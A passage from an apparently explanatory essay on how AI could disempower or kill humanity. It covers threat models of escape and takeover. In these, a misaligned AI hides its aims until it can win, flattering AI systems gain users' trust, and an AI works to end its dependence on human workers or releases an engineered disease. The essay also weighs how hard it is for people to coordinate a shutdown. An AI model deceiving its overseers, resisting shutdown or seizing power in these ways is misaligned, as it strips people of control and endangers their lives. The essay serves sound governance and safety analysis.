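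That is a strong objection to the claim that nobody would be left in control, but it is less reassuring for the billions of people outside the small group, for whom the loss could be just as permanent. The same essay also tries to make the strongest case that everyone could be disempowered. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete to offer flattering, mildly misaligned systems. Users come to prefer AI that plays down the risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify giving it more control. People who insist on accurate advice become a shrinking minority.

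Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence to AI leave out conflict. They include the feedback that makes each loss of influence worse, but not the feedback that would slow the process, such as people organising against it. People act on what they expect. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause major upheaval before the technology arrives. That possibility makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. A backlash might lead to effective controls, or to a conflict in which each side relies more heavily on AI.

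### When dependence gives people leverage

AI's physical dependence on humans can keep people in control only if they notice the danger, agree on a response, accept the losses it causes and act in time.

The point of no return may be hard to notice because a misaligned AI has reason to behave well until it can win. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to open fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. For this reason, EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* argues that a reliable early warning system would have considerable value. Extreme measures would be justified if people knew that a takeover was coming, but controlling AI would be costly and meet fierce opposition.

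Even when a warning is clear, people who distrust one another have to be persuaded to act on it. MIRI's essay describes a hypothetical case in which researchers discover a threat to humanity and find that switching off the internet for three days would end it. No scientist or official has the trust of every major government and political party, so opposition would form at once. If five governments all had to agree and each had an independent 70 percent chance of doing so, the plan would have a 17 percent chance of success.

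How much agreement people need to stop an AI depends on what they plan to cut off. One developer can switch off its own model, but cutting off the electricity or network connections of an AI spread across many countries would require those countries to act together.

Such broad measures also hurt everyone else. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. MIRI's essay also links the 2003 blackout to as many as 90 deaths and the 2021 Texas grid failure to about 700.

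The comparison with Edison is weak, because a tribute is a poor reason to endanger anyone. In the spring of 2020, governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks to slow COVID-19, at a far higher economic cost than either blackout. Hospitals were filling up, and other countries were taking similar steps. People can evidently bear heavy losses when the danger is visible, but many would have resisted the same measures a few months earlier.

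If people shut down shared infrastructure to stop an AI, they might also have to give in first. Homes would lose heating, refrigeration and perhaps water within hours or days, while an AI in a data centre could run on generators or a solar farm. Planning in advance how to cut off only the AI's machines would shift the advantage back towards people.

That leaves timing. If *C* is the cost of stopping an AI, *L* the loss if it causes a disaster and *p* the chance that it otherwise will, stopping it is worthwhile when

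$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose the harm done by stopping the AI doubles every year as society comes to rely on it more, while the possible loss from a disaster stays the same. People who would stop it at a 5 percent chance of disaster this year would need a 40 percent chance three years from now. Waiting makes sense only if the evidence improves quickly enough to make up for the growing harm. In its essay, MIRI expects that it won't, because there will always be respectable experts who think one more step is safe.

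The essay also says that modern AI has nothing like an off switch. That is no longer true inside OpenAI, which has a halt system, but the system works only on computers the company controls.

### Extinction, disempowerment and an AI that doesn't need to survive

Whether people notice a threat, agree on a response and organise matters much more for disempowerment than for extinction. An AI that wants to survive has a reason to keep its workers alive until it can do without them, even if they do none of these things. But people have to use their leverage to remain in charge of their future, and they could fail to do so while machines still depended on them for every chip.

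Bales distinguishes several ways people can lose power. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over them, and incapacitation means that they can no longer build decent lives for themselves. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation. A well-paid technician who maintains an AI's servers might have a good home and a happy family but no influence over the future. An AI that physically depends on its workers has some reason to avoid incapacitating them, but much less reason to avoid disenfranchising them.

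Bales doubts that every powerful AI would want to control civilisation. One with a narrow goal, such as advising on a single trade in the next minute, would gain little from it. The risk is greater if an AI's goals are large and extend far into the future. Such an AI would also want to end its dependence on people, and people who had already lost control might be unable to stop it. For those people, the point of no return for extinction could come years before full closure, even though the AI would still need some of them alive.

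The order changes again if the AI doesn't care whether it survives. Suppose its only goal is to minimise the future warming that people cause. It could achieve this by killing everyone, and because it would need no electricity afterwards, the prospect of its servers failing without human workers would not deter it. The point of no return would then be when it gained the means to kill everyone, for instance with an engineered disease, which could happen before it could pay its own way or build a robot.

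Even this AI would need working computers, and perhaps a laboratory and human helpers, until the attack was under way. People who noticed its preparations in time could therefore cut it off from these. Once it had released the disease, switching it off would no longer save anyone.
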